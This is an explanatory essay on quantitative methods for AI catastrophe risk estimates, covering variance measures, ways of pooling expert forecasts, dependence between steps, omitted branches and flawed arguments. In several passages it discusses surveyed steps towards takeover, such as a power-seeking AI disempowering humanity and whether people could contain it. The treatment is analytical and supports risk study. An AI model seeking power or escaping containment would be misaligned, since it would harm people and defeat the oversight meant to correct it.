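The choice of measure should depend on the question. The last two columns give the results for A, B and C, in that order. The first of these columns covers the original example, and the second covers the version in which A is either 0.9 or 0.001.

| Question | Measure | Original | New A |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would learning this input alone narrow the estimate, in percentage points? | First-order index | 6%, 23%, 43% | 6%, 23%, 43% |
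| Can this input safely be fixed at one value? | Total-order index | 15%, 47%, 68% | 15%, 47%, 68% |
| How much would it improve knowledge of the order of magnitude? | Logarithmic share | 4%, 22%, 74% | 60%, 9%, 31% |
| How can all the variance be divided among the inputs? | Shapley value | 10%, 35%, 55% | 10%, 35%, 55% |
| How much would the whole distribution change, regardless of distance? | Delta index | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.18, 0.5, 0.5 |

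To explain why an estimate has risen, an analyst needs two estimates and the logarithmic ratio of each factor's old and new means, so none of these measures is enough.

If the analyst does not know which question readers will ask, the ordinary and logarithmic shares are the most informative pair. The choice of scale matters little if both shares put the inputs in the same order. If the orders differ, the analyst should look for an input with a small chance of a tiny value, show readers that value, and repeat the calculation with a threshold.

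Analysts should also choose the measure before they see the ranking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. An analyst could therefore try several measures and publish the one that ranks a favoured step first without breaking any agreed standard.

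## Disagreement between experts and dependence between steps

In the three-step example, the probability of C is either 0.02 or 0.38 because one expert cannot decide between the two values. If instead one expert were sure of 0.02 and another were sure of 0.38, the distribution would be the same and C's variance share would still be 43%. The variance share therefore does not distinguish one expert's indecision from disagreement between two confident experts.

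When several experts give ranges, the law of total variance separates their uncertainty (the average of their individual variances) from their disagreement (the variance of their means). Suppose one expert thinks C is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.22, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.18 or 0.38. Each has a variance of 0.01, and their means, 0.12 and 0.28, have a variance of 0.0064. Disagreement therefore accounts for 39% of the total variance.

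The distinction matters more when there are several steps, because a simulation can either keep each expert's answers together or combine one expert's answer for one step with another expert's answer for a different step.

### Mixing experts' answers

In an extreme case with six steps, an optimist gives every step a probability of 10%, so her total is one in a million. A pessimist gives every step 99%, so his total is 94%. The average of the two totals is 47%.

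If a simulation instead picks one of the two experts at random for each step, the mean probability of a step is 54.5%, and the mean of the product is 0.545^6, or 2.6%. Only one of the 64 ways to assign the two experts to six steps uses the pessimist throughout. Averaging the experts' totals assumes that one of them is right about every step, while picking at random for each step assumes that an expert who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next.

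This case came up in a debate about an entry to a 2022 essay contest on AI risk. The entrant, a health economist, had surveyed 42 readers of forums and blogs where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming that advanced AI arrives. The economist then created 5,000 synthetic estimates, each the product of six answers, with a respondent picked at random for each step.

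About half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The economist chose the geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%, as the headline figure. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product, which is then converted back to a probability.

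The choice between mixing and not mixing can be combined with either average:

| Method | Two experts | 42 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers kept together, ordinary mean | 47% | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed, ordinary mean | 2.6% | 9.6% |
| Answers kept together, geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed, geometric mean of odds | 0.1% | 1.6% |

In the survey, mixing different experts' answers across the steps nearly halved the ordinary mean. The economist had examined the correlations between answers and judged them too weak to matter much, but even weak correlations add up over six steps. The choice of average mattered more, changing the result by a factor of six or more.

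### Does uncertainty make catastrophe less likely?

The economist contrasted the 1.6% with 18.7%, obtained by taking the geometric mean of odds for each step and multiplying the six results. The lower figure supposedly corrected the higher one for uncertainty. The argument was that a single low probability makes the whole product low, and a high one elsewhere cannot make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

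Many individual products are low, but uncertainty about the inputs does not lower the mean product. If the inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. In the survey, multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives 9.7%, almost exactly the mean of the 5,000 synthetic estimates, so the simulation was not needed to find that number.

The three-step example shows what uncertainty does change. In the last row of this table, A is 0.2 or 1, B is 0.05 or 0.55, and C is 0.001 or 0.399, which leaves their means as they were:

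| Uncertainty about the inputs | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Original ranges | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Wider ranges | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

As the ranges widen, most of the products get smaller and a few get much larger. The largest rises from 0.152 to 0.219.

The apparent effect of uncertainty reverses if A, B and C are instead the probabilities that three safeguards work, and humanity needs all three to survive. With no uncertainty, the risk is 1 − 0.036 = 0.964. With the original ranges, the mean risk is still 0.964, but the median rises to 0.988. Someone who relied on medians would therefore conclude that uncertainty reduces the risk when disaster requires several steps but increases it when survival requires several steps.

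The economist borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who asked in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) why nobody has detected alien civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Researchers usually estimate the number of such civilisations by multiplying seven factors, including the share of suitable planets that develop life. Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from published estimates and multiplied the draws. The resulting number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but was below one in 30% of cases.

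They also give a simpler example in which nine factors determine the probability of intelligent life at each of 100 billion stars. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the galaxy should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. If each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

Uncertainty has this effect because the same unknown probability, p, applies to every star. The chance that n stars all fail is the mean of (1 − p)^n, which depends heavily on how likely p is to be very small. For a catastrophe with one chance to happen, n is 1, and the chance of escape is 1 minus the mean of p. The analogy therefore fails for a single overall probability, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe this century.

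It works better for a recurring danger. Suppose the three-step estimate is a yearly risk that never changes. If it is known to be 0.036, the chance of surviving 100 years is 2.6%. If it is equally likely to be any of the eight products, the chance is 39%, because half of those products are 0.008 or less. Uncertainty about a constant yearly risk therefore improves the odds of surviving a long period.

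The economist's better argument was about planning. A house with a 10% yearly chance of fire might justify expensive insurance. But if houses wired by a careless electrician have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance, the owner should first find out who did the wiring. Likewise, a 1% risk of catastrophe may call for a different policy than a 50% risk, and a single average hides that difference.

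### Which step separates safe worlds from dangerous ones

The economist used Monte Carlo filtering to find the most informative step, calling synthetic estimates below 3% "safe" and those above 35% "dangerous", then comparing the answers that went into each group. In the three-step example, products below 0.01 could count as safe and products above 0.05 as dangerous. C is low in all four safe cases and high in both dangerous ones. B is high in both dangerous cases but also in half of the safe ones. A is high in half of each group, so it does not help distinguish them.

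Two steps stood out in the survey. The first was whether someone would deliberately instruct an AI to wipe out humanity, which the contest did not count as loss of control. The second was whether an AI seeking power could disempower nearly everyone. The economist recommended studying the second step, which amounts to asking whether people could contain such an AI. If the probability that they could was about 60% or more, the world was very likely "safe".

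Containment was also the only step on which self-described experts clearly differed from the other respondents. Experts thought containment would fail about three times in four, and the rest thought it would fail about half the time. When the economist later discarded the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, containment was the only step whose answers still varied by a factor of ten or more. These results are fair evidence that this group disagreed most about containment, but weaker evidence that containment decides the real risk, because each respondent gave a single number with no range and the comparison used combinations of answers that no single respondent had given.

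### Which average to use

A bet shows why the ordinary mean is right for one person's uncertainty. A player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or 98% of the time, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean of these is 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player gains an average of $5 per game, but someone who believed the 9% figure would refuse to play.

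Pooling forecasts from different people is harder, but there is a good theoretical argument for using the geometric mean of odds. New evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on how well the evidence fits each hypothesis. Suppose two forecasters have odds of 1:1 and 1:100, and both learn something that multiplies their odds by ten. The geometric mean of their odds rises from 1:10 to 1:1, whether they pool before or after updating. If they instead take the ordinary mean of their probabilities, the order changes the result, with pooling first giving 77% and updating first giving 50%.

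Defenders of the geometric mean also cite two large comparisons in which it predicted better than the ordinary mean and the median. But they recommend the ordinary mean for combining models whose assumptions contradict each other, because then at most one model is right. Estimates of catastrophic risk fall between these two cases, because they come from forecasters but often follow from incompatible views of how AI or nuclear deterrence works.

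The theoretical argument and the comparisons both concern forecasts that people hold, so they do not apply to 5,000 synthetic ones. The survey's 2.3% is therefore easier to defend than its 1.6%. Both figures are fragile because very small probabilities strongly affect the geometric mean. A single answer of zero would make the result zero, so the economist changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. Discarding the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

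### What correlation does to variance shares

If the inputs in the three-step example were always either all low or all high, their product could only be 0.0008 or 0.152. Its mean would rise from 0.036 to 0.076, and its variance would more than double.

A milder version is more realistic. Suppose two worldviews are equally likely to be right. Each input has an 80% chance of taking its high value if the pessimistic worldview is right, and a 20% chance if the optimistic one is. Once the worldview is fixed, the inputs are independent. Overall, each input is still equally likely to be high or low, so a chart of the separate inputs would look the same as before, but the correlation between any two of them is 0.36.

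| | Independent | Two worldviews | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the estimate | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| First-order index of A | 6% | 30% | 100% |
| First-order index of B | 23% | 45% | 100% |
| First-order index of C | 43% | 57% | 100% |
| Sum of the indices | 72% | 133% | 300% |

A's index grows fivefold, although A's own range has not changed. Now, learning that A is high makes the pessimistic worldview more likely to be right, which raises the expected values of B and C. The extra importance is real only if the expert would learn something about the worldview from research on A. A technical finding that settled A for reasons specific to A would give the expert little information about B and C.

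If the three inputs always move together, each has a total-order index of zero, because anyone who knows two of them already knows the third. Someone using that index to decide which inputs to fix might conclude that all three are unimportant. The Shapley value gives each input a third of the variance. These shares add up to the total variance, but they do not show that learning any one input would reveal the other two.

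### Keeping the dependence in the model

The simplest remedy is to resample whole experts. In each round, the simulation picks one expert and uses her answers to every question, drawing from her ranges if she gave any. SaferAI's cyber-risk study used this method. It needs no estimate of correlation, but every expert must answer every question, including those outside her specialty. If 42 experts each give single numbers for six steps, it yields only 42 totals, while mixing answers from different experts allows about 5.5 billion combinations. It also captures only the dependence between steps that comes from differences between experts. If one expert's doubts about steps A and B are connected, the analyst still has to ask her about that connection.

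An analyst can represent dependence between inputs by linking their distributions with a copula, but has to choose both the strength of the dependence and the form of the copula. The form matters because two copulas with the same correlation can differ in how often several inputs are extreme at once. In a catastrophe model, those joint extremes may account for most of the mean, and there are no data on unprecedented events to guide the choice of form.

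Grouped indices treat correlated inputs as a single input, so the variance doesn't have to be divided between them. If A and B always moved together but C was independent, the product of A and B would be either 0.04 or 0.4. The group would account for 33% of the variance, C for 40%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 27%. The shares add up to 100% again, but they no longer distinguish A from B.

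The most informative remedy is to make the source of the correlation an input. In the example with two worldviews, the worldview has a first-order index of 45%, about the same as B's. An analyst can also make the expert's identity an input. In the case of the optimist and the pessimist with six steps each, identity accounts for all the variance, because neither expert is uncertain about any step. A tornado plot of the six steps would show six equal bars and would not reveal that the variance comes from the disagreement between the experts.

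A version of Carlsmith's model built in the modelling software Analytica shows how easily the distinction gets lost. For each of the six premises, it fits a normal distribution to the log odds of the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Users can centre these distributions on the median reviewer, on any single reviewer or on their own estimates. The software then draws a probability for each premise and multiplies the six together.

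With the distributions centred on the median reviewer, about 10% of the simulated totals exceed 17%, and about 5% exceed 27%. The developers wrongly describe these as the shares of experts who would give such high figures. The model draws an answer for each premise independently, so most of its simulated experts combine different experts' answers. The developers acknowledge that the answers are probably correlated.

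They did identify the mistake about uncertainty and risk, however. Starting from Carlsmith's own 5% estimate, they widened the distributions step by step, and the median fell to about 0.75% while the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell because the model held each input's median fixed rather than its mean. Widening a distribution of this kind around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 50%, and four of Carlsmith's six credences are above 50%. They recommend using the mean for decisions.

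### Superforecasters and domain experts

The best-known disagreement about catastrophic risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI:

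| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds despite months of discussion. The gap extended beyond AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, experts put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters at 1%. This suggests that differences in general outlook explain some of the disagreement, along with views about particular technologies.

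Individual forecasts also differ much more than the medians do. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecasts for extinction by AI at about one in a million and 37%. For two people at those percentiles, the ordinary mean would be 18.5% and the geometric mean of odds would be 0.07%. Some of this spread may arise because small probabilities are hard to express. When the organisers asked members of the public for the total risk of extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 30 million.

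Most of the disagreement between the two groups concerned the steps after AI becomes powerful enough, or a general outlook that affected every step. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap therefore shrank from ninefold to sixfold, but it should have closed if the groups had disagreed only about whether AI would become powerful enough.

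The tournament also tested a way of choosing whom to trust, by asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the fifth who predicted others best had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. This test is a weak basis for weighting forecasts, because that fifth was only five people, and superforecasters did better on it mainly by predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may have known.

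Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions, all shorter-term ones that have since been resolved. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to take their view of AI progress more seriously, but it provides little evidence about what happens after AI becomes powerful.

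Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about AI progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel when most of its members would accept that AGI exists, under a demanding definition that covers all mainly non-physical occupations. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups give an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The groups' views on AI's likely impact by 2040 are also nearly identical, after superforecasters moved further than experts over nine months.

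Experts and superforecasters also give similar estimates for moderate harms. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts give a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. People who agree about an event of this size may still disagree about the end of civilisation. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with the 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades given by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei.

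The 2026 panel also answered some questions under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the risk that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Such questions are much easier to answer than questions about the correlation between two unknown probabilities, and they let an analyst include dependence between steps. The simulation first draws the speed of progress, then draws every later step from the answers that experts gave for that speed.

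## Uncertainty about the model itself

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps and branches belong in a model and how they connect. A variance decomposition divides only the variance within the model, so it excludes structural uncertainty unless the analyst includes it in the model. For example, a route to disaster that the analyst left out gets no share of the variance.

Suppose a colleague tells the expert in the three-step example about a separate route to the same catastrophe. The two routes can't both happen, so their probabilities add. She thinks the new branch's probability, D, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.10, independently of A, B and C. D has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, slightly more than the original branch's variance.

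| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the estimate | 0.036 | 0.086 |
| Variance of the estimate | 0.00247 | 0.00497 |
| First-order index of A | 6% | 3% |
| First-order index of B | 23% | 12% |
| First-order index of C | 43% | 21% |
| First-order index of D | none | 50% |
| Interaction | 28% | 14% |

C's index has halved because the total variance has doubled, although nobody has learned anything about C. Research that resolved the uncertainty about C would still reduce the variance by 0.00105 on average. Reporting this absolute reduction next to the percentage therefore helps, because unrelated branches do not change the absolute figure.

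D changes the shares only because the expert is unsure of its probability. If she were certain that it was 0.05, the mean would still rise to 0.086, but C's index would stay at 43%. Stable shares are therefore not evidence that a model is complete.

Omitting a step makes the estimate too high, the opposite of omitting a branch. Suppose the original branch leads to catastrophe only if a last safeguard also fails, and the probability of that failure is either 0.25 or 0.75. Adding this step to the original model halves the mean to 0.018 and lowers C's index to 31%. People who estimate catastrophic risks disagree about whether the method's estimates are usually too high or too low.

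### Does splitting an event make it look unlikely?

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each stage and a 2% chance overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%, and Trump went on to win.

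Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who split an event into many stages and multiply the probabilities tend to get an answer that is much too low, for three reasons.

The main mistake experts make when multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is failing to condition each step on the earlier ones, although whatever caused step A may also favour step B. In the two-worldview version of the three-step example, the pessimistic worldview becomes more likely if A happens, so the correct probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.324 for B given A, and 0.26 for C given both. Their product is 0.051. An expert who forgot to update would multiply 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and get 0.036, which is 29% too low. Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know the rule update too little, because imagining a surprise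 affects them less than experiencing one.

Splitting an event into steps can also make the estimate too low because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, as Carlsmith noted. If an event with a probability of 80% is split into ten steps, the steps need an average probability of about 98%. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will get at most 35% for the event. Finally, the list of steps may leave out other routes to the same outcome. Critics of Carlsmith's six premises make a related point when they treat an AI catastrophe as the default and ask how many things must go right to prevent it.

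Yudkowsky's most scathing example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would succeed. Kaufman had multiplied his estimates for each step needed. In a reply added to Yudkowsky's post, he said that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter doubted that anyone could condition about 30 probabilities correctly. For example, Kaufman's figures implied only a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step.

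Defenders of splitting say it corrects a different error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. "A laboratory leak starts a pandemic that leads to war" may sound more plausible than "a pandemic leads to war", although it cannot be more probable. Writing down a probability for each step exposes the mistake. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project routinely split questions into stages. But Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online explainer, warns that readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy may find an argument with many stages more persuasive.

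The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that listing many routes to disaster can cause the reverse problem, an overestimate of the total risk. If an expert gives each of ten independent routes a 5% chance because 1% feels overconfident, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 40% instead of about 10%.

The multiplication rule is correct, so the dispute is about how well people apply it. There is little evidence on this. Silver's forecast is a single case that a critic picked once it was going wrong, and nobody in the exchange compared split and unsplit forecasts for a large set of resolved questions. There are some signs that the steps in AI estimates are connected. Of the 15 pairwise correlations between the probabilities Carlsmith's reviewers gave for his six premises, 13 are positive, though there were few reviewers. It seems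 reasonable to worry about a downward bias when a list is long, its steps share causes and none of its probabilities exceeds 90%. An analyst can check for this bias as Carlsmith did, by using a version with fewer steps, but should give that version to different experts.

### Branches that people forget

The evidence on forgotten branches is better. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe experiments they had published in 1978, in which people judged a fault tree for a car that will not start. One group of college students saw a full tree with six named causes, such as battery, fuel and ignition problems, plus a category for "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees with only three of the named causes plus the catch-all. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused.

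Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". One pruned tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The full-tree group had attributed 46.8% of failures to these causes and the catch-all together, so the catch-all should have been six times as large in the pruned tree, but it only doubled. The students who saw the pruned tree assigned most of the missing share to the three causes it still listed.

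A second experiment had the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes missing from a fault tree: the missing causes do not come to mind, people are unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree. A student would have some reason to trust it, since they might assume that an expert had drawn it and left out only rare causes, but the analyst who drew it does not have that reason.

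The experiments measured consistency between groups rather than accuracy, so they do not prove that the longer tree gave the right answer. But they show that adding a branch labelled "other" is a weak remedy for an incomplete model. Experts will probably assign that branch too little probability, and they know far less about routes to human extinction than mechanics know about cars.

### A race instead of a sequence

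A model can also include all the right events but connect them badly. The health economist who surveyed 42 readers about AI risk explored this possibility in a second essay. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe follows if six premises come true, and the order of events outside that sequence does not matter. The essay instead models a race between an AI escaping human control, a technical solution that makes AI permanently safe, and unrelated disasters such as nuclear war. Whichever happens first rules out the others.

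The economist fixed each step's probability at its survey average and drew only the dates at random from people's answers, so any change in the result had to come from the model's structure. The estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The median estimates were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution. A model that used only these medians would always have the solution arriving too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and the race between catastrophe and solution includes such cases. In the model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

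Part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is bad news, because in some simulated futures another disaster happened before AI could cause one. Drawing dates at random also mixes different respondents' answers again, which may create favourable sequences that none of them believes in. The model also assumes that a single discovery would make AI completely safe. The economist acknowledges that the new model is not better than Carlsmith's in every way, so 6.7% should not simply replace 9.8%. Still, the result fell by about a third without a change to any step's probability, and varying Carlsmith's six inputs would not have revealed this.

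More realistic structures also need more inputs. Puy and colleagues found in 2022 that more detailed models tend to give more uncertain outputs, because the added inputs are uncertain too and interact with the others. For example, in a single branch where every step has a squared coefficient of variation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the product is 1.5 times its mean with three steps, 3.2 times with six and 7.5 times with ten. Splitting a step avoids this growth only if the expert is more certain about the parts than she was about the whole.

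Jackson and colleagues held a workshop for 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling, many of whom doubted that the available data justify more complex models. When evidence is poor, extra detail can amplify the noise and give a false sense of accuracy. The participants could not say which AI risks call for fault trees, which for event trees and which for networks of conditional probabilities. Most current models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt.

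The workshop also concluded that many current methods may give only lower bounds on the total risk, since they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. This warning is sensible, but it holds only if the probabilities for the included scenarios are not too high. A model that omits routes that account for half the risk and overstates the rest threefold will overestimate the total.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

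When an estimate is extremely small, the possibility of a mistake can matter more than anything in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and S for a sound argument, the full probability is:

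P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the probability of catastrophe with a flawed argument is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

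A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions miss many errors, though biomedical papers are only a rough guide to risk assessments.

A risk estimate may be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before physicists knew that radioactive decay heats it. A variance decomposition of Kelvin's estimate would have divided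 the uncertainty among quantities such as the Earth's temperature and how well it conducts heat, and assigned none to radioactivity because his model didn't include it.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but they argue that a risk of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

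For larger estimates, Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be negligible, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. This is true if flaws are rare, but few people would give a list of judged steps towards an AI catastrophe a 99.9% chance of having the right structure. With less confidence in the model, the correction can be large in either direction. Suppose the expert in the three-step example gives her original model an even chance of being adequate. Her overall probability falls from 0.036 to 0.023 if she would put the risk at 0.01 when the model is inadequate, and rises to 0.118 if she would put it at 0.2.

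### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York could create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and any dangerous strangelets they produced should eventually destroy stars. A team of physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

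The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated limit on the probability of a disaster. The limit would then hold only if the probability of a disaster were less than about one in 1.5 million even when the argument was wrong.

Another safety argument for RHIC did have a flaw. Critics noticed, after the collider had been running for five years, that the argument did not account for the anthropic shadow, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that experts overlook serious errors, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

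Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that such figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. They rest on the absence of something that astronomers would expect to see if the risk were higher, so they do not show how far below the bound the risk lies. It could be exactly zero, as current theory implies. An analyst who entered two in a billion as a best guess would be mistaking an upper bound for an estimate.

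A bound is also no more reliable than its assumptions. A second team used the survival of the Moon to bound the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. Its bounds ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 billion, depending on what it assumed about strangelets. Neither team said how confident it was in its assumptions.

Kent suggests that anyone who relies only on a bound should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk equalled that bound. A bound of two in a billion per year, over ten years and with a world population of six billion, means 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The first team also wrote that the bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but the bound would have allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period.

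Independent arguments can make a safety case less likely to fail because of one mistake. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that any black holes it created would not be dangerous. Several theories predict that tiny black holes decay at once. If they did not decay, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, so ordinary matter would have trapped those that cosmic rays create. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design but don't think it settles the matter, because they know of no good way to estimate the probability of disaster if the whole argument fails. Kent argues that the theoretical arguments and astronomical bounds for RHIC are not fully independent, because the bounds rely on theory too.

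### Structure as an input

An analyst can include some structural uncertainty by making the choice of model an input. In each round, the simulation picks one of several models, each with a probability equal to its weight, and then draws that model's inputs. The earthquake forecast that Porter and colleagues trimmed treats its competing modelling choices this way.

Branch D is the simplest possible case. Giving it a probability of either 0 or 0.10 is the same as choosing between a model without the second route and one with it. The table shows how the results depend on the weight of the model that includes it:

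| Weight of the model with D | Mean of the estimate | Share of variance from the choice of model | First-order index of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.037 | 4% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.046 | 27% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.086 | 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 0.126 | 27% | 31% |

Weights of 10% and 90% give the same variance shares, although the mean is nearly three times as high at 90%. The share depends on both how undecided the expert is between the models and how much their results differ. A small share can therefore mean that she has nearly ruled out a model that would change the estimate substantially.

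In weather forecasting, Bayesian model averaging combines the forecasts of several models and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI risk, but no model of an unprecedented catastrophe has a record of predicting one, so the weights have to come from judgement and need to be elicited as carefully as any other input.

Model weights that add up to 100% imply that one of the listed models is adequate. Suppose an expert gives two models weights of 70% and 30%, then says there is a 40% chance that both are badly wrong. Their weights should fall to 42% and 18%, and the remaining 40% should go to a model that nobody has written down. To finish the calculation, she needs the probability of catastrophe if both models are wrong. Ord and colleagues could not estimate the equivalent probability for the colliders. If she behaves like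 the mechanics, she will give the unwritten model too little weight.

Astronomers have tried to estimate this kind of error from data. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compares two methods for combining independent measurements of the same quantity. One gives each measurement some probability of being completely wrong, in which case the analyst relies on her prior beliefs. The other assumes that each measurement may have an unknown bias and a stated uncertainty that is too small by an unknown amount. In Hatfield's examples, both methods typically doubled the central uncertainty and made extreme values many orders of magnitude more likely. The two typically disagreed about the extremes by a factor of about ten. Hatfield notes that both methods are themselves models and can be wrong.

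These methods use disagreement between independent measurements to estimate hidden errors. If there is only one measurement, the second method needs the analyst to supply the likely size of the errors. Experts' estimates of a catastrophe are poor substitutes for independent measurements, because experts read the same arguments and may share the same blind spots.

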